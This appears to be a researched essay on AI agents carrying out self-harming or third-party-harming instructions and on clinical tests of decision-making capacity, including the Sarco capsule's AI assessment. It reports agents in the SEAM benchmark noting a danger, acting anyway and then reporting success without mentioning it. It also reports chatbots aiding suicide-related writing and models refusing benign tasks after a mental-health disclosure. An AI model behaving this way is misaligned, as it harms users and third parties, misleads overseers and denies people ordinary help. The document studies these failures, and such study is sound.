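The proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, made harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of their five configurations had low rates partly because they often failed to finish tasks, completing only 24.2% to 65.5% of the benign twins. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort looped until it ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful-variant runs, so its harmful booking rate of 0.2% is not evidence of caution. Zhou and colleagues call the same model at low effort the only one both safe and useful, with 3.6% harmful bookings and 83.6% of benign twins completed. Claude Opus 5.5 looks about as good, with no harmful bookings and 78.4% of benign twins completed, though it stopped without booking on a fifth of them.

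The person at risk in SEAM is a third party who never appears in the conversation, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about self-harming instructions. Nobody in these tasks has accepted the risk, so an assistant that stops or asks is clearly right. A user who gives a self-harming instruction may have accepted the risk, so the agent has more to find out after it notices the harm. The users in SEAM also want to avoid the harm and will mention it if they know, whereas someone who means to hurt himself may hide it. SEAM doesn't show whether agents would do better with their own users, because they often know more about them, or worse, because they defer to people about their own affairs.

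### Noticing the harm and going ahead

On tasks that led agents to the fact about the person, the general-purpose models opened the right page in at least 99.3% of runs, so missed pages do not explain the harmful bookings. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the same pages outside the task and asked whether to proceed, the models using reasoning answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. While acting, these models carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, including many they had recognised: they had answered "stop" for more than four-fifths of the harms they carried out.

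Many also wrote down the conflict during the task and confirmed anyway. In one run, the agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this "a potential safety issue", and booked the scan. A later build of DeepSeek stated the conflict in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, and the other reasoning models examined did so in 50% to 69%. They then typically reported success without mentioning the danger. These percentages are less reliable than the ones from the server logs, because AI judges classified the written reasoning and what a model writes may not be what drives its action, but the results of the separate questioning are consistent with them.

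Zhou and colleagues replayed runs up to the final page and asked the agent whether the action should go ahead. This cut harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. Agents answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was in the record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it several screens earlier in an email. A confirmation box that appears just before a transfer could fail in the same way, so it needs to repeat relevant facts from earlier, such as rent arrears the user mentioned an hour ago.

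A general instruction to be careful reduced harmful bookings but did not prevent them. When one added sentence told DeepSeek to check the screen for anything unsafe, the rate fell from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with reasoning. In a control test, agents ignored budget limits that appeared only on screen even more often than they ignored safety limits, which suggests that part of the problem is a general difficulty in acting on information shown on screen.

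These results support using a separate program that collects the relevant facts, assesses them together and can hold the action. Models gave far better answers in that role than as agents, but they also answered "stop" on 9% to 15% of the benign twins. If one instruction in a thousand were harmful, a checker that caught 95% of harms and wrongly stopped 12% of safe instructions would raise about 126 false alarms for every harm it caught. Ordinary instructions should produce fewer false alarms, because the benign twins were designed to closely resemble harmful instructions, but the risk of false alarms is another reason to begin with a question rather than a refusal.

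A separate checker still needs the relevant facts, which may lie outside the task. Zhou and colleagues put some facts in an email that the agent had no reason to open, and left those runs out of their main results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash opened the email in none of the runs without reasoning and 6% of the runs with it, and made the harmful booking more than 90% of the time in both cases. The hospital letter showing that a cancelled delivery would be dangerous is probably also somewhere the agent has no reason to look. An agent could search the user's mail before carrying out any grave instruction, but many users would reasonably object to software reading their mail for signs of illness.

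### Detecting distress in conversation

Researchers have measured how chatbots respond to people in crisis in far more detail than SEAM measures anything about the user. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI models, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. Many of the simulated users were difficult edge cases, and automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that clinicians had helped to define. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Even among the newer models, one near the top of that range could not be relied on to protect a manic user's savings.

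Many of the remaining failures arose when models treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some helped with farewell notes or with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. This is worrying for agents, because they are built to carry out practical tasks. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the evaluation, adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, with a model urging the user to seek support and then supplying what he asked for. An agent that did the same would give the user a helpline number and still send the transfer.

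Models are worse at recognising subtle signs of risk than open statements. Grin Lord, the chief executive of Mpathic, observes in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that most people at risk don't say so directly and instead show it through behaviour over time. A model that starts each conversation afresh cannot notice a pattern that a clinician would see by meeting the same person every week. According to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI has tried to address this by letting ChatGPT keep "safety summaries", short notes of earlier warning signs that it uses only when a serious concern arises. The first version covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not help a user who is about to give away his savings.

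OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in severe cases where the risk emerges from context rather than from an explicit request. This finding is relevant to instructions that would gravely harm the user, but OpenAI's examples of harmful requests to agents are planning violent attacks and committing fraud, which hurt other people.

In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely fixed them on its own website by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found mixed results and also credited the system prompt with improving the model's handling of harmful requests.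 A company that builds an agent on the same model writes its own system prompt and may leave those instructions out. However, Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps it tested were not generally safer than the versions developers use.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, reports that scores rose after an update from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental-health conversations and from 0.874 to 0.933 for self-harm intent. OpenAI says it used a language model to grade whether each reply avoided content that its policies disallow. These scores are not detection rates, because a model can pass by giving a harmless answer to a user whose distress it did not detect. They may also understate everyday performance, since OpenAI describes the test conversations as close to a "worst case".

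Newer tests cover more than emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped to build, partly because most earlier evaluations had concentrated on crises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update, covers both that benchmark and tests with adversarial simulated users. These tests still only involve conversation, whereas an agent also needs to take a user's distress into account when handling a payment or a cancellation. SEAM gives good reason to doubt that an agent that recognises distress will do so.

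Some cases would remain hard even with perfect detection. Anthropic sorts its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous requests, and acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous. An instruction to cancel a delivery, given without explanation, is more ambiguous than almost anything a person would say about their feelings. Distress also does not prove that someone lacks capacity, so a detector can only prompt a check, not decide its outcome.

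### When disclosing a condition leads to refusal

An agent that looks for signs of vulnerability may start refusing vulnerable people ordinary services. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks and their benign counterparts. The study ran each of 176 tasks under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

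Several models refused more of the benign tasks after reading that sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them with no biography, 38.1% with the plain one and 46.0% with the disclosure. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%. More than half of the increase in both models came from the plain biography, so a large part of the effect was unrelated to mental health. The further effect of the disclosure was usually modest and not always statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

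The disclosure gave some protection, raising the share of harmful tasks that DeepSeek 3.2 refused from 56.8% with the plain biography to 61.9%. But when Yildirim added a short prompt designed to suppress refusals, the model refused none of them under any condition. The extra caution therefore mainly affected honest users, because anyone determined to bypass it could use such a prompt.

It is not clear why the sentence had this effect. The models may apply stricter rules to people they class as vulnerable, a safety filter may react to the words, or the extra text may distract from the task. In a smaller test on three models, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so a general reaction to health information is a less likely explanation. Yildirim does not conclude that stigma is the cause. The tasks were not instructions that would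 harm the user who gave them, so the study cannot show whether a disclosure would help an agent recognise one.

If a man with bipolar disorder tells his agent about it and the agent then balks at booking his train tickets, he will probably stop telling it things. When he later decides to give away his savings, the agent will lack the one fact that should have made it pause. A developer can avoid much of this by having the agent consider a diagnosis only after the instruction itself has crossed the threshold for grave harm. The agent would then book the train tickets without comment but ask a question before transferring the savings.

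## How clinicians assess capacity and how often they err

When an AI agent pauses before carrying out an instruction that would gravely harm the user, it has to find out whether the user has the capacity to give that instruction. Doctors face the same problem with patients and can assess capacity through an interview based on an agreed list of abilities. They usually skip the interview because the law presumes that adults have capacity and most patients give no reason to doubt it. They tend to assess capacity formally when a patient seems confused or unexpectedly refuses treatment.

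### The four abilities

Most assessments follow an account by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, in which a person with capacity can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that those facts apply to them, reason about the options and express a choice.

A patient can understand the facts about her condition without appreciating them, that is, without believing that they are true of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry describes an elderly woman whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what they have told her, including that she may die without the operation, but she also talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

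*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) gives sample questions for each ability. Suppose a doctor puts them to the man who cancelled his medicine after reading on a website that it only eases symptoms. The doctor first has to tell him that stopping suddenly is dangerous, because not having known this is not evidence about his capacity, and he may well restart the deliveries once he knows. If he still wants to stop, the interview could go as follows.

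| Ability | What the doctor asks | An answer that shows the ability | An answer that raises doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What have I told you about the medicine, in your own words? | It controls my illness, and stopping suddenly could put me in hospital. | It's a kind of vitamin. |
| Appreciation | What do you believe will happen to you if you stop? | I could get very ill, and I'd have to watch for it. | Nothing. That only happens to sick people, and I was never sick. |
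| Reasoning | What makes stopping better than cutting down slowly? | The side effects keep me from working, and I can't face two more months of them. | I want to stay as well as I can, so I'm stopping today. |
| Expressing a choice | What have you decided? | To stop. | To stop. No, to carry on. No, to stop. |

The doctor may think it foolish to risk a hospital stay for the sake of two months' work, but the man has still shown that he can reason. Appelbaum's criterion concerns how a person reaches a decision, because patients have a right to make unreasonable choices.

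The answer "I was never sick" is harder to judge. A man who gives it may be deluded, or he may distrust drug companies and think the manufacturer invented his illness. According to the Stanford entry, assessors have to distinguish people who have lost touch with reality from people who reject medical advice for doctrinal or cultural reasons, such as a Christian Scientist who believes that only prayer heals. The distrustful man may therefore have capacity. But on Feinberg's view he still does not consent to the danger, because he doesn't believe in it, so a capacity test alone cannot establish valid consent.

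Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague turned these questions into a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. It takes about 20 minutes and produces a score for each ability. There is no pass mark, so the assessor has to use the scores and everything else they know about the patient to decide whether the patient has capacity.

The interview also needs different content for each decision, because someone must decide which facts the patient has to understand. In *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT-T and MacCAT-CR*, Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) asked 21 experts to do this for a single class of Alzheimer's drugs. After two rounds, the experts agreed on 85% of the proposed features of the treatment, 90% of the benefits and 88% of the risks. A developer would need a similar list for every kind of grave instruction an agent might receive.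 Karneboge and colleagues also report that only 4% of psychiatrists use tools like the MacCAT-T.

### The Mental Capacity Act and the duty to help

The test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which the bill for England and Wales would have used, divides capacity slightly differently. Some researchers treat the two tests as equivalent, reading the Act's "use or weigh" as appreciation and reasoning, but the Stanford entry reports no real consensus on this. The most obvious difference is that the Act also requires the person to retain the information. A user with dementia might understand an agent's explanation of a transfer but forget it before the confirmation appears.

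Both tests apply to one decision at one time. Someone may be able to choose between two phone contracts but not to decide whether to sell a house, and may be able to make the second decision once a sedative has worn off. The philosophers Fogal and Schwan explain this in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* by distinguishing a general ability from the opportunity to use it. A footballer who has not slept still has the general ability to play football, but can't play well this morning. Similarly, a user who is exhausted at four in the morning may have intact abilities but a poor opportunity to use them. That is a reason for an agent to ask again later, not to treat him as incapable.

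Under the 2005 Act, nobody may find that a person lacks capacity "unless all practicable steps to help" them have failed. Appelbaum suggests steps such as treating a fever, teaching the patient about the illness, or bringing in a trusted friend when fear gets in the way. He also recommends that, where possible, clinicians assess a patient at least twice, at different times, before concluding that the patient lacks capacity.

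This duty becomes awkward when the decision is to die. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) notes that the assisted dying bill would have obliged professionals to help people gain the capacity to decide to end their lives. It warns that some might see this as shading into helping them make the decision. An agent could face the same problem with any grave instruction. If it keeps explaining and rephrasing until the user gives an answer that passes, it may have helped him understand or only coached him. Asking him to explain the danger in his own words, as Appelbaum does, makes coaching less likely than asking him to click "yes".

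### Whether the standard should rise with the risk

Appelbaum discusses a 75-year-old woman who refuses the amputation of a gangrenous leg, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor of 15 years thinks she has become confused and perhaps depressed. Appelbaum would respect her refusal if she has the four abilities, but because her life is at stake, he would require a relatively high level of each. In Re T, an English court likewise held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required".

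The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known defence of this sliding scale in 1989. They argued that assessing capacity makes sense only because society wants to protect people from choices they are in no condition to make, as well as respect their freedom to choose. If society valued only freedom, doctors would follow any choice a patient could express. Any threshold is therefore a compromise between freedom and protection, and protection should count for more when a mistake would do more damage. A patient who refuses a safe, life-saving treatment should have to show more ability than one who accepts it.

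Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected that ability does not depend on the stakes. The Stanford entry illustrates the point with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether failing means missing breakfast or losing a place at chef school.

The sliding scale can also have the odd result that a patient has the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Suppose the man with the medicine meets the low threshold but not the high one. The doctor will respect his choice if he decides to keep taking the medicine, but overrule him if he decides to stop. His decision seems to count only if he makes it the way his doctor wants. Culver and Gert argue that the purpose of finding someone competent is to let them decide either way.

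The philosopher Mark Wicclair added that assessors who believe in paternalism could set the standard for risky choices so high that no patient meets it. They could then call any patient with a dangerous preference incompetent, and the rule against overruling competent patients would protect no one. He also suggested that people may be confusing risk with complexity. Dangerous decisions often demand more ability because they involve more facts.

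In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications on that question. Of these, 22, including one by Feinberg, favoured raising the threshold for capacity as the risk increases. Another 12, including Wicclair's, favoured keeping the threshold fixed but requiring more evidence that a person meets it when the risk is higher. The other seven, including Culver and Gert's, endorsed neither view. The most common objections to a rising threshold, each raised in 11 publications, were that it is paternalistic and that it could mean a person has the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.

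Requiring more evidence avoids most of the mismatch. The man's capacity is then the same whatever he chooses, but his doctor must be surer of it before letting him stop. How sure depends on how bad each possible error is. If approving an invalid request is nine times as bad as blocking a valid one, the doctor should be at least 90% confident, and if it is 99 times as bad, at least 99%. The Mental Capacity Act uses the balance of probabilities, under which the doctor accepts whichever answer is likelier. That standard would be right only if the two errors were equally bad. Some philosophers doubt that the two approaches differ in practice.

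The difference matters more for an AI agent, because an agent that lacks evidence can get some by asking another question or waiting until morning, without telling the user that he is incompetent. An agent's refusal also has milder consequences than a doctor's finding of incapacity, which passes the decision to someone else and can lead to forced treatment.

Clinicians mostly use the sliding scale, regardless of what philosophers think of it. Fogal and Schwan note that guidelines from the main American professional bodies endorse it. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists in general hospitals, one psychiatrist described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. Another assessor had found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a therapist established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, the psychiatrist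 found that she had capacity. Other support may have contributed, but if the threshold for capacity rises with risk, the new risk estimate could have changed the verdict without any change in her.

### How often doctors disagree and what they miss

In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) filmed 16 healthy older people and 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease answering a standard capacity interview. Five physicians with experience of assessing dementia patients watched the recordings, without knowing who had a diagnosis, and judged each person competent or incompetent. They agreed on 98% of judgements about the healthy group but only 56% of those about the patients. Their kappa for the patients was 0.14, which was not significantly better than chance (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Seven of the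 ten pairs of physicians differed significantly.

These physicians could not ask follow-up questions, which may have made agreement harder, though an agent reading a transcript would be in much the same position. Appelbaum reports that kappa rose to 0.46 when researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply. Several groups have found even higher agreement on MacCAT-T scores, but assessors still have to turn those scores into a verdict. Assessors can also agree and all be wrong. Appelbaum acknowledges that there is no clear standard for checking a clinical judgement of capacity, and different instruments identify different patients as impaired.

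*Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) pooled 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. About 26% of patients on general medical wards lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. Clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked it. For 1,000 ward patients, these figures would imply that about 260 lack capacity and that clinicians miss about 150 of them. The review recommended the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a short structured interview, as the best available tool.

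| Result per 1,000 ward patients | Clinicians' ordinary judgement | Aid to Capacity Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Lack capacity and the check catches it | 109 | 211 |
| Lack capacity and the check misses it | 151 | 49 |
| Have capacity but fail the check | 39 | 71 |
| Share of those who pass but lack capacity | 18% | 7% |

The two columns come from different studies, and the estimates behind them are imprecise (clinicians may recognise anywhere from 30% to 53% of incapacity). Even so, clinicians' ordinary errors are mostly failures to notice incapacity. They miss most of the patients who lack capacity, but when they decide that a patient lacks it, they are right about three times in four. Appelbaum attributes part of this to physicians often being unaware of a problem. An agent that questioned everyone who gave a grave instruction would avoid that failure, but it would wrongly refuse more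 people if it treated every failed answer as final.

Among healthy older people, the 7% in the last row would fall to about 0.6%, because so few of them lack capacity. Nobody knows how common incapacity is among people who tell an agent to give away their savings, so the developer would not know the error rate of even a well-tested interview.

Software might take over some of this questioning, but it would still be unclear what to measure its accuracy against. *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* (2026) found that there was still no standardised procedure for assessing these patients and that the treating physician made the judgement.

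### Capacity and depression in assisted dying

Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008), in *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying*, interviewed 58 people in Oregon who had asked a doctor for aid in dying or contacted an organisation that helps people obtain it. A psychologist gave them standard questionnaires and a diagnostic interview at home. The researchers mixed the recordings with interviews of terminally ill patients who had not asked for aid in dying, so that the psychiatrist who checked them would not know who had.

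Fifteen of the 58 met the criteria for depression. Of the 18 people known to have received a prescription by the end of the study, three were depressed, and all three died by taking the medication within two months of the interview. No mental health professional had seen any of the three before the study. Two said depression had no influence on their decision. The third, an elderly woman with cancer, said it had some influence. She later received treatment, and her wish to die persisted after a psychiatrist recorded that her depression had lifted.

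Three out of 18 is one in six, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. Only 28% of the people the organisation invited took part. Ganzini and colleagues also used generous criteria, counting symptoms such as fatigue towards depression even when the cancer might have caused them. In a 2015 affidavit to the High Court of New Zealand, Ganzini cited the study when explaining where other jurisdictions could improve on Oregon's practice.

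Oregon doctors refer very few of these patients to a psychiatrist or psychologist. The Oregon Health Authority counts two referrals among the 400 people who died under the Act in 2025, four among 421 in 2024, and 83 among 3,691 since 1998, or about 2%. If even 4% of the people who died in 2025 were depressed, that would be about 16 people. The figures leave out anyone who saw a psychiatrist and was then turned down, so the referral rate among all applicants is probably higher. The law requires referral only when a doctor suspects impaired judgement, and a doctor can reasonably think that a depressed patient's judgement is sound. But that is hard to assess in someone the doctor barely knows, and in 2025 the typical patient and physician had known each other for four weeks.

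Wilkins, Brendel and colleagues describe how the University of California, San Francisco's medical centre chose to require a mental health assessment for every patient seeking assisted death, although California's law does not. Whether this catches many more invalid requests depends on what the assessors can detect, and many assessors doubt their own ability. According to *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide*, only 6% of Oregon psychiatrists surveyed were very confident, and 43% somewhat confident, that they could make such a judgement. Ganzini and colleagues explain that the question concerned a single evaluation. Longer evaluations might be more reliable, but dying patients have little time for them.

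Capacity assessments ought to be most careful when patients request assisted death for psychiatric illness. *Capacity Evaluations of Psychiatric Patients Requesting Assisted Death in the Netherlands* (Doernberg, Peteet and Kim, 2016) examined 66 case summaries, published by the Dutch review committees for 2011 to 2014, for evidence on each of the four abilities. In 36 cases the summary gave only an overall judgement that the patient had capacity, sometimes even when the patient had a psychotic disorder. Five summaries mentioned all four abilities. The physicians disagreed about capacity in eight cases, and the committees generally accepted the view of the physician who performed the euthanasia, even when the disagreement was not explained.

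The physicians may have assessed more than the summaries show. Doernberg and colleagues accept this possibility but think it more likely that the committees do not expect a high threshold. Either way, a committee that reads only "the patient had capacity" cannot tell a careful assessment from a careless one. An agent could at least keep a record of the user's answers.

Clinicians who work with dying patients disagree about how much these findings matter. The end-of-life psychiatrist Wilson Jones opposed the English bill in *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death* (2026), partly because experienced clinicians often find that a patient lacks capacity after a junior doctor has found that the patient has it. Shaw, Trachsel and Elger argue in *Assessment of decision-making capacity in patients requesting assisted suicide* (2018) that doctors are generally too paternalistic towards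 terminally ill people, and that it is wrong to assume that a depressed patient cannot consent to assisted suicide.

### How depression can pass the test

The four abilities concern what a person believes and how they get from those beliefs to a decision. The test excludes their values so that an assessor can't declare a Jehovah's Witness incompetent for refusing a blood transfusion, or a dialysis patient incompetent for finding life on the machine unbearable. But depression can change a person's values. A depressed man may know that stopping his medicine could kill him, believe that this could happen to him, and reason that the medicine isn't worth the bother because he no longer cares what happens to him. He has all four abilities, though he might have cared a great deal a month earlier.

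Appelbaum reports that 20% to 25% of patients hospitalized with depression are impaired in at least one element of capacity, compared with about half of those hospitalized with acute schizophrenia. Milder depression may not impair capacity at all. Critics reply that these studies used instruments like the MacCAT-T, which cannot detect a change in how much a person cares about their own life. The critics do not dispute that depressed people usually understand and reason well, and the low figures show only that.

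The same problem is starker in a small study of anorexia by Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and colleagues, who interviewed ten young women with the illness. All ten scored very well on the MacCAT-T, but several explained that being thin mattered more to them than family, work or life itself. Hope and colleagues later suggested that some patients do not hold such a preference before they see a doctor. A patient overwhelmed by a feeling she knows to be false has to justify her refusal somehow, and the doctor will accept "I would rather risk death" as a logical reason. If so, the interview partly creates the evidence it is meant to collect. Similarly, a user could respond to an agent's question about why he wants to give everything away with a reason he thought of only when asked.

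Philosophers and clinicians have proposed several fixes. Culver and Gert would let an assessor judge a choice irrational if it does serious harm and most reasonable people would reject it. This test would cover a severely depressed patient who refuses, out of fear, a treatment that helped her before. But it would also make the dialysis patient's assessment depend on majority opinion about how much suffering is enough.

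A simpler rule would exclude anyone with the diagnosis. Ganzini and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of forensic psychiatrists thought that major depression should automatically make a patient incompetent to obtain assisted suicide. They argue that assessors should give most weight to whether such a disorder is present, because its influence on a decision is hard to determine. The rule would be more consistent than individual judgement, but it would turn away people like the woman whose wish persisted after she recovered. That may be justified for assisted dying, where an error is fatal. But an agent that applied the rule to every grave instruction would deny millions of people with depression ordinary control of their money and medicine.

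The psychiatrist Scott Kim proposes that assessors ask whether the values behind a decision are the patient's own, and whether they appeared with the illness. Someone who stopped taking antidepressants three weeks ago and began wanting to die soon afterwards would raise concern. Kim would apply this cautiously, since people change their minds, and a serious illness can teach someone what they care about. His approach also helps little with patients who fell ill too young to have earlier values to compare. John Peteet, who co-wrote the Dutch study, said in Psychiatric News' *Measuring Capacity in Cases of Physician-Assisted Dying* that full capacity for this decision has emotional as well as cognitive elements. But as the Stanford entry points out, nobody has a principled way to separate helpful emotions from harmful ones without first judging the decision, and a test that expected typical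 emotions could wrongly fail autistic people.

The capacity test matters even more if clinicians also use it to decide when to intervene with suicidal patients. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 paper, describes a proposal by Large and Ryan under which clinicians could coerce a suicidal patient only if the patient lacked capacity, however high the risk seemed. Under that rule, a depressed person who answered the test questions well could refuse help.

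Wilson Jones cites a study of 92 terminally ill cancer patients in which 47% of those with major depression had a high desire for a hastened death, compared with 12% of the others. She writes that many patients in her own practice at first wanted their lives to end, but none still wanted to hasten death after appropriate support. Her patients had all reached a psychiatrist, so they may not resemble people who seek assisted dying with a settled mind, and the woman in Ganzini's study is a counterexample. But these cases do suggest that to distinguish the two kinds of wish, an assessor would have to know what the person wanted before the illness, or see what they still want after treatment. The depressed man and the dialysis patient might give identical answers today, so better questions about the decision would not separate them.

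## Automated tests of capacity

Philip Nitschke, an Australian former doctor who founded the assisted-dying campaign group Exit International, developed the Sarco, a capsule in which a person can end their life without a doctor present. He has proposed that an AI program, rather than a psychiatrist, should judge whether a person has the capacity to choose death and decide who may activate the capsule.

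### From three questions to an AI interview

The capsule's original check was short. According to DW, a user first needed a psychiatric evaluation. Once inside, they had to answer questions about who they were, where they were and whether they understood what would happen if they activated the device.

The first two questions test orientation, meaning whether a person knows basic facts about themselves and their surroundings. Someone delirious or very drunk might fail them, so they have some value as a last check before an irreversible act. But orientation is not one of the four abilities that make up capacity. The third question tests one of those abilities, understanding, but only of a single fact.

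Suppose a severely depressed man wrongly believes that he has bankrupted his family and that his death will save their house. He knows his name, where he is and that he will die, so he correctly answers questions about all three. A doctor who asked him why he wanted to die would probably hear about the bankruptcy within minutes and could check whether it was real.

In 2022, Nitschke described a more demanding test in proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand*. The test would follow guidelines that Cameron Stewart, a law professor at the University of Sydney, published in 2011. Applicants would also take the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common test of cognitive function. The online assessment would take one to two hours, and applicants who passed would receive a code to activate the capsule.

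| What an assessor needs to know | Original three questions | 2022 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether the person knows what the device does | Whether they grasp and retain the main facts, including the risks and the effect on others |
| Appreciation | Barely tested | No separate criterion |
| Reasoning | Not tested | Whether they can explain how they reached the decision |
| Expressing a choice | The person's own act | The person's own act |
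| Voluntariness | Not tested | Whether they can show that nobody has unduly influenced them |

This plan is much closer to a clinical assessment, but the depressed man might still pass. He can explain his decision clearly, and the explanation is sound apart from the false belief behind it. His memory and concentration may also be good enough to pass the cognitive test.

Nitschke also told proto.life that applicants without a serious physical illness would have to be over 50, so that they had "significant life experience". In the same interview he argued that a competent adult's informed, rational decision to die can never be premature. If he is right, the age limit wrongly refuses competent younger people, and if he is wrong, a test of capacity alone is not enough.

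In the current version, the applicant talks to an animated character. Farrant reports in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* that someone who passes would have 24 hours to activate the capsule before needing to retake the test. There would be no waiting period, so they could use the capsule immediately after passing. Nitschke says early versions of the software work, but nobody has independently validated them, so outsiders cannot know how often they are wrong. For now, he hopes to run the test alongside psychiatric reviews.

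The software has not yet been used to decide a real case. The capsule's only reported use was in September 2024, when a 64-year-old American woman with an immune disorder died in a wood in the Swiss canton of Schaffhausen. Nitschke said afterwards, in remarks that Futurism reproduced, that the AI part "wasn't working" at the time and that a Dutch psychiatrist had assessed her. He described the usual procedure as "talking to a psychiatrist for five minutes, and we did that", whereas a structured capacity interview takes about 20 minutes. He intends to include the software in a new capsule for couples, where it would have to establish that neither partner was just going along with the other.

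### The position of the Swiss authorities

On the day of the woman's death, the Swiss health minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, told parliament that the capsule did not comply with product-safety law or the law on chemicals, as Swissinfo's *Assisted suicide* reports. A Schaffhausen prosecutor had already warned Exit International's lawyers that anyone who operated it there could face criminal proceedings, according to ABC News' *Several people detained in Switzerland in connection with 'suicide capsule'*.

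The government has nevertheless declined to propose a specific ban. Swissinfo's *Swiss government sees no need for special law on Sarco suicide capsule* reports that the government declined because a ban would cover the capsule only in its current form, and because the government wanted to see the results of the cantonal investigations first.

*Sarco suicide capsule does not fulfil definition of a therapeutic product* (2024), a statement by the Swiss medicines regulator Swissmedic, contradicts some early reports that a Swiss medical board had approved the capsule in 2021. It explains that no Swiss authority authorises medical devices in advance, and that the capsule is not a medical device anyway because its purpose is the opposite of a medical one. The same reasoning might exclude the AI test from medical-device law. If so, that law would not require Nitschke to show that the test is accurate.

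Police arrested several people after the death, and prosecutors opened proceedings for inciting and aiding suicide. They held Florian Willet, co-president of the group that arranged the death, for 70 days and released him after ruling out intentional homicide, according to TechSpot. Swissinfo's *Journalist data can be used to investigate suspicious Swiss suicide* reports that the Federal Supreme Court has since let investigators examine the devices of a photographer who was present, because she is a suspect herself. Fehlmann's *Staatsanwaltschaft darf Dokumente von Anwalt zu Sarco-Kapsel sichten* (2026) reports that prosecutors also gained access to documents from a law firm that had advised Willet's group. The government's two objections are to the capsule, not to how its users are assessed, so a more accurate test would not make the capsule lawful.

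### Whether software would be fairer

Nitschke argues that doctors are unreliable gatekeepers. He told Farrant that he has often seen that "the same patient, seeing three different psychiatrists, gets four different answers". He thinks psychiatrists bring preconceived ideas about suicide to the interview and treat a healthy person's wish to die as a symptom. He concedes that software might be biased too, but says developers can work to remove its biases.

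The low agreement among physicians who judged the same recordings of Alzheimer's patients partly supports him. The four-abilities test does not prevent a real doctor from reasoning like the fictional one in *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*, who took the sculptor's request as proof of incapacity.

Software would not necessarily do better. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared language models with human experts on decisions about support for people with such disorders. The models were inconsistent too. Their self-ratings of intellectual humility were higher than the experts' (an average of 41 against 29), but were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. An admission of possible error in a model's output is therefore not necessarily a sign of more careful judgment.

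A test can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by passing everyone. Somebody has to decide how much ability is enough to pass, so the developer's views on suicide can influence every verdict. Wicclair worried that paternalistic assessors could set the standard so high that nobody met it. A campaigner who regards ending one's life as a human right might set it too low, and this would affect every applicant, whereas patients who meet a biased psychiatrist can ask for another.

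Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, made a related objection in 2021. Farrant quotes her as saying that technology "is never neutral" and that such systems could entrench existing inequalities while hiding how they reach decisions. The concern about inequality seems stronger than the one about secrecy, because a program can save every question and answer for others to check.

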